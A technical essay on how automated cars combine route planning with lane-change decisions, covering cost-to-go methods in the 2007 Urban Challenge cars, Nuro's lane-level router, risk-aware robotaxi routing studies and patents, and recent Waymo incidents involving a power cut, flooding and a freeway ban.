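This is the recursion from the ramp example, with the trip cut in two at the planning horizon. If the cost-to-go is exact, the car makes the same choice as it would with a single planner for the whole trip.

A route planner that ignores lanes can easily break the first condition. *AutonoVi* (Best, Narang and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that finds the shortest route once, on a graph of roads, and searches again only in special cases such as a missed turn. Each step of the route lists the lanes from which the car may turn, but a separate program has to get the car into one of them. Suppose the route joins a four-lane road on the right and turns left from the far lane 100 m later. If the car averages one lane change per 100 m of trying, and successes come at random, it will complete all three changes in only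 about 8 percent of attempts.

The second condition fails when the manoeuvre planner plans only a few seconds ahead. Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi (2025), in *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving*, simulated a car approaching an exit behind a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, on a two-lane road with a 50 km/h limit. A planner with a 5 s horizon overtook the vehicle and couldn't get back in time for the exit. Their planner, which searches a tree of manoeuvre sequences, stayed behind the vehicle and took the exit. It made a similar choice in another test, where the left lane ended and the 5 s planner got stuck in it. The longer search raised the median computing time from 52 ms to 114 ms.

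Whether overtaking is a mistake depends on how much time a missed exit adds, so looking further ahead isn't enough to settle it. If the exit is 150 m away, driving there at 50 km/h instead of 20 km/h saves about 16 s, ignoring the time needed to accelerate. If a missed exit adds two minutes, overtaking is worthwhile when the chance of getting back into the exit lane in time is above 87 percent. If it adds twenty minutes, the chance must be above 98.6 percent. A 5 s search could make this decision correctly if it had the right cost-to-go for each lane, because that figure covers everything after the fifth second.

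### Cost-to-go in a 2007 robot race

Two cars that calculated a cost-to-go for every point on their maps took first and second place in the Urban Challenge, a 2007 race on mock city streets organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues (2008), in *Junior*, describe the runner-up, which came from Stanford. Junior's route planner divided the map into small pieces and solved this equation for each piece x:

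G(x) = minᵤ [ c(x, u) + Σᵧ p(y | x, u) G(y) ]

Here G is the cost-to-go, u is an action such as changing lanes, c is mostly the time the action takes, and p is the probability of ending up in piece y. The equation has the same form as the POMDP equation for belief and value, but it minimises cost instead of maximising reward and treats the state as known.

Junior's planner could set the chance of completing a lane change at each piece as low as 10 percent. At that rate, a car with ten pieces left before its turn has a 65 percent chance of changing lanes in time, and a car with twenty has an 88 percent chance. Waiting to change lanes therefore raises the expected cost, so Junior tended to change lanes as early as it could.

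Junior's steering program simulated several paths a short way ahead and scored each by its travel time plus the cost-to-go from its end. If a slow vehicle blocked the right lane shortly before a right turn, the program compared the time saved by passing with the chance of missing the turn and the delay that would cause. Montemerlo and colleagues also added a time penalty for left turns across traffic, so the car sometimes took a slight detour to avoid one.

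The winner was Boss, from Carnegie Mellon University. Urmson explains in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that Boss had a best path to its goal from every waypoint on the map, so if it missed a turn at an intersection, the new best path was available instantly.

Boss also sent information back from the manoeuvre level to the route level. If another vehicle blocked its way through an intersection for 15 s, the program penalised that movement and let the route planner look for an alternative. When it found a road blocked, it added a large penalty for using that road, then halved the penalty after each fixed period without a new sighting of the blockage. The shrinking penalty is a rough substitute for a belief about whether the road is still closed. Urmson notes that the car can waste time by repeatedly going back to a road that never reopens.

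### Nuro's lane-level router

Junior's 10 percent chance of changing lanes applies to each piece of map, so cutting the map into smaller pieces would raise the overall chance unless the designer adjusted the figure. Jones, Haas-Heger and van den Berg (2023) remove this problem in *Lane-Level Route Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* and make the calculation fast enough for a whole city. They work at Nuro, which makes delivery robots, and have also used the method for heavy trucks on highways.

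Their map divides every lane into cells. A cell has at most one neighbour on each side, plus one or more successors further along the lane. Let f(ℓ) be the probability of completing a lane change within a distance ℓ. Jones and colleagues require that dividing a stretch of road in two doesn't change the result:

f(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) = f(ℓ₁) + (1 − f(ℓ₁)) × f(ℓ₂)

In other words, the car succeeds in the first part, or fails there and succeeds in the second. The change must also be impossible over zero distance and certain over an infinite one. Only one kind of function meets these requirements:

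f(ℓ) = 1 − exp(−αℓ)

The parameter α is the average number of successful lane changes per metre of constant trying. At α = 0.01, the car needs 100 m on average to change lanes and succeeds within 100 m in 63 percent of cases. It succeeds within a 50 m stretch in 39 percent of cases, and two such stretches together also give 63 percent.

The router chooses among these actions in each cell, where c is the cost of driving through the cell:

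| Action | Where the car goes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | The next cell in its lane | c |
| Change lanes | The neighbouring lane with probability f, otherwise the next cell in its own lane | c + c_lc if it succeeds, c if it fails |
| Forced change | The neighbouring lane, always | c + c_lc + (1 − f) × c_flc |

The small cost c_lc discourages needless lane changes. The larger cost c_flc applies to forced changes, which traffic would normally have prevented. The model includes forced changes because without them, any cell from which the car might drift into a dead end would have an infinite cost-to-go, and so would much of the map.

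The result is an ordinary MDP that covers roads and lanes together and uses Junior's equation for the cost-to-go. In one constructed example, the short way to the destination needs a lane change before a left turn, and the long way needs none. As c_lc rises, the router switches from the short way to the long one. In another example, a ramp joins a three-lane highway. If the designer adds a cost for passing through the merge, the router moves the car into the middle lane before the merge and back to the right lane afterwards.

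### Solving a city in one pass

The usual methods for an MDP update all the states repeatedly until their values stop changing. Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes, processes each state only once. It starts at the destination and repeatedly finalizes the value of the unfinished state with the shortest known route to the destination. This works because each state's value depends only on states nearer the destination, which the algorithm has already finished.

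Uncertain lane changes can upset that order, since an action has two possible results and one may be a setback. Jones and colleagues therefore require monotonicity, which means that after the best action in any cell, every possible next cell must have a lower cost-to-go than the present one. Staying in the lane and making a forced change always satisfy this, because each leads to one cell and adds a positive cost. An ordinary change that succeeds also lowers the cost-to-go, or trying it wouldn't have been the best action.

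The difficult case is a change that fails. Since the router could have chosen a forced change instead, the failure can leave the car at most c_lc + c_flc worse off than success. Putting that limit into the equation gives:

G(present cell) − G(next cell in the same lane) ≥ c − f(ℓ) × c_flc

The difference must be positive. Because f(ℓ) is always less than αℓ, it is positive whenever the cost per metre, c ÷ ℓ, is at least α × c_flc. When cost is distance, the designer can set c_flc as high as 1 ÷ α, which is 100 m at α = 0.01.

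On a map of Mountain View, California, with 666,292 cells, the single pass took 0.38 s on a server processor. Two standard methods took 1.7 s and 5.5 s. They discounted future costs by a tenth at every step, so anything 50 steps ahead hardly counted. Without the discount, they would probably have taken even longer.

Many route planners save more time with A\*, which uses the straight-line distance to guide the search. Jones and colleagues show that this distance is not a valid guide here. For a car in the wrong lane just before its turn, each metre forward shortens the remaining drive by a metre but also leaves one metre less in which the lane change might succeed, and the two effects cancel out. With 10 m cells and α = 0.01, a valid guide can use only about 5 percent of the straight-line distance, which is too little to help much.

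### What the wrong lane adds

For a car one lane away from where it needs to be, with x metres left, the formulas give an added cost of:

c_lc + exp(−αx) ÷ α

The table shows the results for c_lc = 5 m and c_flc at its maximum. The two values of α come from the Nuro experiments, but the distances are illustrative.

| Distance to the turn | Chance of changing in time, α = 0.01 | Added cost, α = 0.01 | Chance of changing in time, α = 0.00128 | Added cost, α = 0.00128 |
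|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 99% | 6 m | 47% | 417 m |
| 100 m | 63% | 42 m | 12% | 692 m |
| 50 m | 39% | 66 m | 6% | 738 m |

At α = 0.01, the choice of lane hardly matters half a kilometre before the turn. A manoeuvre planner using these figures could stay in a faster lane until the rising cost of doing so exceeded the benefit, without a special rule for when to prepare for an exit.

The same model can describe the freeway experiment, where the car needs three lane changes in 1,000 m. If it tries constantly, its probability of completing all three is 99.7 percent at α = 0.01, but only 14 percent at α = 0.00128. A planner that succeeds 80 percent of the time corresponds to an α of about 0.0043, and one that succeeds 95 percent of the time to about 0.0063. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that α depends on the manoeuvre planner's skill as well as the traffic. A company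 that improved its planner's estimates of other drivers should raise α, and some routes that were too risky would become the best ones.

Jones and colleagues show on a real street map how much α can matter. At α = 0.00128, the most likely route to a nearby destination was 859 m long and included several right turns, a left turn and a U-turn, but no lane changes. At α = 0.01, the route was 125 m long with one lane change. The formula suggests that the difference comes from how much the lane change adds to the short route's effective length. If the car had 50 m in which to change lanes, that route would count as 125 + 738 = 863 m at the lower α, slightly more than the 859 m route, and as 191 m at the higher α.

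Cell length also affects the route. The car can attempt only one lane change per cell, so with 100 m cells it can't plan to cross several lanes in the last 100 m before a junction. Cells of 10 m allow this but can make the map about ten times as large.

### The ceiling on a missed turn

The condition that makes the router fast also limits the penalty for a missed turn. A forced change is always available in the model, so being one lane off never adds more than c_lc + c_flc, or 105 m at α = 0.01, even if the real detour is 20 km. Jones and colleagues explain that a designer can use travel time instead of distance, with c_flc set to 1 ÷ (α × top speed). At a top speed of 30 m/s, a forced change then adds 3.3 s, even if the next exit is twenty minutes away.

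A larger c_flc would break monotonicity. A car that misses an exit and faces a long detour is further from its destination than it was a moment earlier, and the single pass relies on this never happening.

The ceiling changes when the car starts to move over. Suppose the car prefers the right lane, and driving in the left lane adds a fraction k to the cost of each metre. If it starts trying X metres before a left exit, it fails with probability exp(−αX). The average distance it drives in the left lane is X − (1 − exp(−αX)) ÷ α. If a miss adds M metres, the expected total is lowest at:

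X = ln(1 + αM ÷ k) ÷ α

The next table uses α = 0.01 and k = 0.25, a value from the street-map experiment. The detours are calculated for a speed of 90 km/h.

| Cost of still being in the wrong lane | Where to start trying | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m (the router's maximum) | 161 m before the exit | 20% |
| 3 km (two minutes) | 480 m | 0.8% |
| 30 km (twenty minutes) | 709 m | 0.08% |

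With the ceiling in place, the car would reach the exit in the wrong lane one time in five. A designer could reduce k to 0.01, so that the car starts trying to change lanes 462 m ahead and fails 1 percent of the time. But it would then move over just as early for a turn where missing it only means driving round the block.

A real car can't change lanes when the adjacent lane is full. Jones and colleagues say it could stop and wait for a gap, but that missing the turn is often better. The router has already calculated the best action for every cell, so the car has a new route immediately, as Boss did. But the detour is no shorter, and the router didn't include it when choosing where to start changing lanes.

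They also tried removing the ceiling, which lets the router allow loops, so a car that fails to change lanes can drive round and try again. This is more realistic, but it requires one of the slower, repeated methods. The faster method may be good enough for a delivery robot on a grid of city streets, where a missed lane change often adds only a few hundred metres, but it suits a truck on a rural freeway less well.

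### What the router cannot learn on the way

The formula for lane changes does not account for earlier failed attempts. It gives a car that has tried for 300 m without success the same chance of changing lanes over the next 200 m as one that has just started trying. But the first car's failure suggests that the traffic is dense or the drivers are unwilling to make room.

Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.00128, depending on the traffic. Before the car starts trying, its chance of success within 200 m is 55 percent. If it tries for 300 m and fails, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lower value to 93 percent, and the chance of success in the next 200 m falls to 27 percent. A car that updates its belief this way might give up on the exit early and look for a better alternative, but the failure would not change the plan of a router with a fixed α.

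Jones and colleagues note that α can vary by location without breaking monotonicity, as long as c_flc changes with it. A fleet could therefore lower α on busy roads so that the router starts lane changes earlier there. They describe using live traffic data as ongoing research. Even with such data, α would be an average over drivers, so it wouldn't include a belief that the driver in the next lane is timid and has just slowed down.

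For a turn several kilometres away, leaving individual drivers out of the route calculation does little harm, because the car will be among different drivers by then. Traffic density changes more slowly, so the calculation should include it. Drivers' intentions matter most in the last few hundred metres, where the planner's search and the router's average represent the same lane change differently.

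The chance of a lane change and the cost-to-go also depend on each other. The chance depends on how small a gap the car will accept, which should depend on what the car loses by waiting. A planner that receives a high cost-to-go for the wrong lane may accept smaller gaps, which makes α too low there. An engineer could measure success rates separately for urgent and optional changes, but the router would then need a different α for each.

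### Recent ways of joining the levels

Some researchers give the manoeuvre planner a sense of urgency instead of a full cost-to-go. Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PALCAS*, use reinforcement learning to train roadside computers that advise automated cars when to change lanes. Part of the reward compares the time left before a car's exit with the time needed for its remaining lane changes:

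urgency = −1 ÷ (1 + exp(time left − time needed))

Each lane change takes 2 s on an open road, and longer if entering the next lane would be unsafe. Suppose a car has 10 s left and two lanes to cross. On an open road it needs 4 s, and the urgency is close to 0. If traffic increases the time needed to 8 s, the urgency is −0.12, and at 16 s it is almost −1.

Unlike a fixed α, this measure responds to the cars around the vehicle. The roadside computers also share average traffic densities, which helps with conditions further ahead. Ibork and colleagues report that more cars reached their destinations in simulation than with the other methods they tested. But the urgency stops at −1 and depends only on time and traffic, so two exits can have the same urgency even if missing one would cause a much longer detour.

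A network can also learn the value of each lane from experience. *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* (2019) tests a car that starts in the leftmost lane, 300 m from an exit on the right, with six other vehicles in the way. All seven vehicles start at 21 m/s, so the exit is about 14 s away. A plain tree search never found a way to the exit, so it stayed in its lane to avoid the penalty for changing. Adding a trained network addressed this by giving the search an estimate of what lay ahead. Close to the exit, the estimated value fell in every lane except the rightmost. The network had in effect learned a cost-to-go for each lane, but for a task with only two outcomes, making the exit or missing it.

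Research on driving systems that learn from camera images usually aims to make the car follow its given route. Wu takes recorded junctions and builds a route for each direction the car could have taken, extending about 80 m ahead. He then scores every candidate path against each route, so that the planner learns to choose a different path when the commanded direction changes. Eighty metres is about four seconds of city driving, which is too short to show how much a wrong turn would lengthen the trip.

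*Beyond Waypoint Regression* may offer a way to supply that figure. Its planner gives every candidate path a learned cost, and an engineer can add an outside penalty to that cost while the car is driving. The test used a penalty for breaking a traffic-light rule. A router's cost-to-go could be added in the same way if its units matched those of the learned costs.

### Two planners or one

The strongest reason to keep two planners is the size of a combined model. Combining the possible intentions of just ten nearby drivers with every cell on the Mountain View map makes about 680 million states, even without the drivers' positions and speeds. Most of this detail would be unnecessary, since the intentions of drivers near the car are irrelevant to streets at the other end of the city.

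Separate programs are also easier to test. Engineers can run a router on an empty map and check which action it picks in every lane, which is how Jones and colleagues found the 859 m loop. If a car with a single planner took that loop, engineers would have to work out whether the cause was the map, the traffic model or a belief about one driver.

The usual objection to separation is that the programs duplicate work and may produce conflicting answers. Ilievski and colleagues describe this problem between the planner that chooses manoeuvres and the one that turns them into paths. The manoeuvre planner has to solve part of the path planner's problem to avoid choosing an impossible manoeuvre, and its answer can still conflict with the path planner's because it leaves out some constraints. Nuro's router has a similar problem. Its lane-change formula is a simplified copy of the manoeuvre planner,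 so the router may send the car to an exit that the manoeuvre planner can't reach.

Exchanging a few numbers would remove much of this conflict. The router can send the cost-to-go for each lane, including the full detour after a missed turn, and the manoeuvre planner can send back how often its lane changes succeed and which roads are blocked. Junior and Boss had parts of this exchange in 2007. Combining steering and speed in one search saved a lot of time in Gupta and colleagues' crowd simulations, but that doesn't imply a similar gain here. Steering and speed affect each other at every moment, whereas a route and a lane change interact mainly near turns.

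The exchange is not enough when the car can learn something on the way that changes the best route. Suppose the queue for an exit adds either 1 minute or 10 minutes, with equal probability, and driving on to the next exit adds 4 minutes. A router that uses averages counts the queue as 5.5 minutes and sends the car on. But the car could stay in the next lane until the length of the queue is visible, then join it if it is short and drive on if it is long. If the car can still merge into the queue at that point, the expected delay is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 minutes.

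To find this plan, the router would need a cost-to-go for every combination of lane and belief about the queue. With ten levels of belief, the Mountain View map would grow to almost 7 million states, and a second independent queue would bring it to almost 70 million. A designer could keep the number down by tracking only the queues near the next few exits.

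## How robotaxi services choose routes

A car's route determines which merges, blocked views and crowded crossings it encounters. If the route has no left turns across oncoming traffic, for example, the car's manoeuvre planner never has to estimate whether an oncoming driver will yield. A robotaxi company can therefore reduce risk by improving the manoeuvre planner or by choosing a different route.

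Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, tells passengers that the best route for its cars may differ from the one a human driver would take. The car plans its route before the trip but may change it on the way to avoid a busy intersection. It may also need a new route if it misses a turn or if traffic keeps it out of a turn lane. Nuro's lane-level router accounts for the chance of such failures when it chooses a route, but Waymo doesn't say whether its router does.

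Waymo normally bases the fare on the most direct route, so a detour takes up the passenger's time but doesn't raise the price. The company loses the use of the car for those extra minutes, which gives it a reason to keep detours short.

### Pricing a manoeuvre or excluding a road

Patents show two ways to build this caution into a router, although a patent is not evidence that any company uses the method. *System and method for routing using intersection costs* (Ho, Blumenberg and colleagues, 2020), a patent belonging to the company rideOS, assigns a separate cost to each manoeuvre at a junction. A simple road map represents a junction as one point, so it cannot store different costs for a left and a right turn. The patent replaces the point with a small network that has one link for each permitted manoeuvre. If the cost is 60 s for an unprotected left turn and 10 s for going straight on,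 the router turns left only when doing so shortens the rest of the trip by more than 50 s. The costs can also depend on weather, the angle of the sun or missing lane lines, and can be different for cars with human drivers.

The other approach removes a road from the map. *Route Planning for an Autonomous Vehicle* (Iagnemma, 2019), a patent application for the company nuTonomy, describes a router that drops any route the car cannot drive safely or reliably. Fog, for instance, might reduce the sensors' range and therefore the car's safe speed. If that speed is below the minimum for a road, the router rejects every route that uses it. The program can base this judgement on earlier drives or on simulations. One drawback of relying on earlier drives is that a fleet that stops using a road also stops collecting evidence that it could now handle that road.

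In *Capability-Based Routes for Development, Testing and Operation of Safe Automated Vehicles*, Lippert and Winner work out in detail how to match a road's demands to a car's abilities. Their map records who has priority at each junction, the speed limits, the width of the roads and the angles at which they meet. A car's proven abilities cover ranges of the same quantities. The router gives a junction no penalty if one of these abilities covers it, and an infinite penalty if none does.

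They tested this on a map of central Darmstadt, Germany, using the same start and destination each time. Each added ability shortened the route.

| Ability added | What the new route could include |
|---|---|
| None | Only junctions where the car has priority, including a left turn with a green arrow |
| Give way to cars and bicycles from the right, at 80–100°, in 30 km/h zones | A short cut through a residential area |
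| The same, at 50–70° | A left turn that avoids a detour near the end |
| Give way to oncoming cars and bicycles in 30 km/h zones | Unprotected left turns |
| Give way to oncoming traffic, including rail vehicles, at up to 50 km/h | The shortest route |

The method handles protected and unprotected left turns differently even when the two junctions have a similar shape. It also bars a car proven to handle junction angles of 80 to 100 degrees from using a junction at 78 degrees, however long the detour. Lippert and Winner did not test the routes with a real vehicle, and their matching left out pedestrians and anything that might block the car's view. A route that passes this check could therefore include a blind turn that the car handles badly.

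### A citywide budget for left turns

Li and Zardini (2026), in *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, study the same choice for a whole fleet. To maximise profit, their program chooses which Manhattan streets to equip for automated cars, which passengers to carry and which routes to use. It uses New York taxi records for May 2024, with about 200,000 trips a day, and a network of about 7,000 one-way street segments. The operator can spend $600,000 on equipping streets and has 16,000 vehicle-hours a day, or about 667 cars running around the clock.

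They then limit the number of left turns by the whole fleet:

Σₚ (left turns on route p × trips using route p) ≤ LT

Here LT is the total number of left turns allowed in a day. The program enforces the limit by adding the same charge to every left turn and adjusting the charge until the total is within the limit. At a charge of $0.50, for example, it chooses a route with two left turns over a route with none only if the first earns at least $1 more. A trip that would earn $1.20 but can't avoid three left turns is no longer worth accepting, because the charges add up to $1.50.

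Li and Zardini solved the problem for each of the 31 days with a range of limits on left turns. A tight limit greatly reduced both profit and the number of passengers served. As they loosened it, both rose and then levelled off. An operator could therefore probably eliminate some left turns at almost no loss, but each further cut would reduce profit and passengers served by more.

The limit on left turns is a crude measure of risk. The map has no information about signals, so a left turn with a green arrow counts the same as one across oncoming traffic. The model also leaves out the left turns that empty cars make between passengers. The fleet meets a tight limit partly by turning passengers away, and if those people travel in other cars, human drivers may make the left turns instead.

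### Where the avoided traffic goes

When enough cars avoid difficult places, it affects everyone else on the road. Deveaux and Härri simulated a morning rush hour in Monaco with about 22,700 passenger vehicles (*On the Traffic Impact of Risk-Aware Autonomous Vehicle Routing Strategies*, 2021). They picked seven roundabouts and junctions that previous research suggested would be hard for automated cars because of heavy traffic, poor markings, pedestrians or blocked views. Human drivers took the fastest route, while automated cars took the fastest route that avoided all seven, however much longer it was. Every vehicle recalculated its route every five minutes.

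In the simulations, the share of automated cars ranged from 0 to 60 percent, with ten runs for each share. As the share rose, automated cars moved to side streets and their trips took longer. Human drivers used the space they left on the main roads, and their trips took less time. The average trip time for all vehicles hardly changed.

Once automated cars made up 20 percent of the traffic, the queues at the busiest time were about 1 km longer in total. Automated cars emitted about 5 percent more carbon dioxide per kilometre than the others, probably because they spent more time in queues and on hilly side streets. When at least half the cars were automated, total emissions rose by about 4 percent, or 2 tonnes each morning. The simulation assumed gasoline engines, so an electric fleet would use more electricity instead of producing more exhaust.

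These results come from an extreme rule in a small, hilly city with few alternative roads. A fleet that makes up a few percent of traffic would probably not cause the same queues. Deveaux and Härri point out that longer queues might move some of the risk, such as rear-end crashes, from the main roads to the side streets. They did not simulate crashes, so the study does not show whether avoidance makes anyone safer.

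### When a longer route is safer

A detour replaces one risk with several smaller ones. A car that avoids a left turn by going round the block might cross the junction twice, turn right three times and drive an extra 800 m. The following crash rates are invented:

| Part of the trip | Crashes per million | Number on the detour | Total for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
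| Straight crossing | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Kilometre of driving | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The detour has a total of 4.3 crashes per million trips. If the left turn has 5, the detour avoids 0.7 crashes per million trips. If the detour takes 90 s longer, passengers spend about 36,000 extra hours in the car for each crash avoided. A company might accept that delay to avoid a severe crash, but probably not to avoid a scraped bumper.

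Small changes reverse the comparison. If people crossing the side streets raise the rate for right turns to 1.5, the detour's total becomes 5.8 and the left turn is safer. The left turn is also safer if a better manoeuvre planner reduces the left turn's rate to 4. A company should therefore update its router's turn penalty, like Nuro's α, whenever it improves the driving software.

The three routing studies support the claim that a router can avoid difficult manoeuvres. None of them measured crashes, so they do not support the claim that avoiding these manoeuvres makes the whole trip safer.

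### Roads that may turn out to be closed

A router can't account for a flood or a closure that is missing from its data. The Canadian traveller problem, which the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced in 1991, models this situation. A traveller has a complete map, but some roads may be blocked, and the traveller discovers a blockage only on reaching it.

Imagine a robotaxi with a choice of two roads. A road over a hill takes 16 minutes and is always open. A road through an underpass takes 10 minutes, but after rain the underpass may be flooded, and the car can't see the water until it has driven for 6 minutes. It would then have to drive 6 minutes back and take the hill road, for a total of 28 minutes. If the probability of a flood is p, the underpass route takes an average of:

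10 × (1 − p) + 28 × p = 10 + 18p minutes

The underpass is the better choice if p is below one third. A router that ignored possible flooding would always choose the underpass, and one that excluded every road that might flood would always choose the hill.

Choosing a route when an underpass may be flooded is a POMDP whose steps last minutes instead of fractions of a second. The hidden state is whether the underpass is flooded, the actions are the roads the car can take, and an observation is a view of the water or a report from another car. The equations for belief and value are the same as for the freeway ramp.

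With one-minute steps, the QMDP shortcut makes the familiar mistake of assuming that the car will know about the flood after the first minute. Turning back at that point would bring the total to only 18 minutes.

| Probability of a flood | Hill road | Underpass, true average | Underpass, QMDP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 min | 11.8 min | 10.8 min |
| 50% | 16 min | 19.0 min | 14.0 min |
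| 80% | 16 min | 24.4 min | 16.4 min |

A QMDP router would therefore choose the underpass at any probability of flooding up to 75 percent. It would make the same mistake every minute until the car reached the water.

A fleet can often learn about a road before any of its cars gets there, because the same storm affects many roads. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the rain is heavy. Heavy rain floods the underpass with probability 0.6, and lighter rain does so with probability 0.05. The probability of a flood is then 19 percent, so the car should take the underpass. If another car then finds that a similar underpass across town has flooded, Bayes' rule raises the probability of heavy rain to 80 percent and the probability that the first underpass is flooded to 49 percent. The underpass route now takes an average of 18.8 minutes, so the car should go over the hill instead. A router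 that treated the two underpasses as unrelated would still send the car through the underpass.

Keeping an exact belief about a whole city is much harder. Twenty roads that may each be open or closed have more than a million combinations. Boss avoided this calculation by putting a shrinking penalty on blocked roads. The basic problem also assumes that the traveller can turn back, which may be impossible on a one-way street with traffic behind.

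### The San Francisco power cut

A real incident points to a failure of manoeuvre if a more capable driver would have avoided the trouble on the same route, and to a failure of route choice if the same car would have avoided it had the router had data on the road's condition. Both can be true of the same incident.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that driverless cars stopped mid-trip and disrupted traffic. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer.

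Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

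Its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the area. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the rest. The total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, so dividing it by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate for dark signals.

The stops also affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), filed jointly with the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and in seven incidents stationary cars blocked public transport. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. SFMTA believes that its records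 miss many incidents but acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Waiting for confirmation was a failure of manoeuvring, since a driver able to judge each dark junction without help could have kept going on the same route. But the delay at a junction also depended on how many other cars were asking for help, and a router could have taken that into account. Suppose a route has ten dark signals and the car has a 5 percent chance of requesting confirmation at each. If answers take 20 seconds, the expected delay is 10 seconds. If they take ten minutes, the expected delay is five minutes, and a three-minute detour around the area becomes worthwhile. The detour would also leave fewer cars waiting for the same remote workers.

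The power cut covered so much of the city that many trips would have had no such detour. The remaining strategic decision was whether to run the service at all. Waymo was detecting signal failures as early as noon, so suspending service earlier might have prevented many of the stops, although it would also have left people without a ride.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests and a way to mark a region as without power. In POMDP terms, the marking gives a car a better initial belief about whether traffic signals will be dark, so the car requests confirmation less often. This reduces delays at junctions, but Waymo doesn't describe the marking as a way to route cars around the region.

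### Flooded streets and freeway closures

An incident during a flood in 2026 was a clearer failure of manoeuvre. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. A better router could have kept the car away, but the car should have stopped once it detected the danger.

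Waymo's first remedy was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it submitted the report. Restricting roads can prevent the dangerous situation within hours, while correcting and testing the driving software may take months. But the restriction protects cars only from floods the company can predict.

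A different problem arose in San Francisco on 18 November. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. Stopping kept it out of the water but blocked one of the few lanes that other vehicles could still use. The router may have had no way to know about the flood in advance. Once the car arrived, it needed both a new route and a safe manoeuvre to get out of the lane. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). The following week, it agreed to pause service in San Francisco before the next storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

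Regulators can also limit which roads a fleet may use. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The department cited repeated incidents of this kind and one in which a car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on another freeway. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site and no cars collided.

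An up-to-date map of closures might have kept the three cars off that stretch of road. A manoeuvre planner that detected the work zone could also have kept them out, even with an outdated map. The police incident was more clearly a failure of manoeuvre planning, since no router could be expected to predict where officers would slow traffic.

Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California restriction applies until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. In the meantime, a robotaxi taking a passenger to the airport avoids freeway merges and work zones but has to handle the junctions and pedestrians in town.
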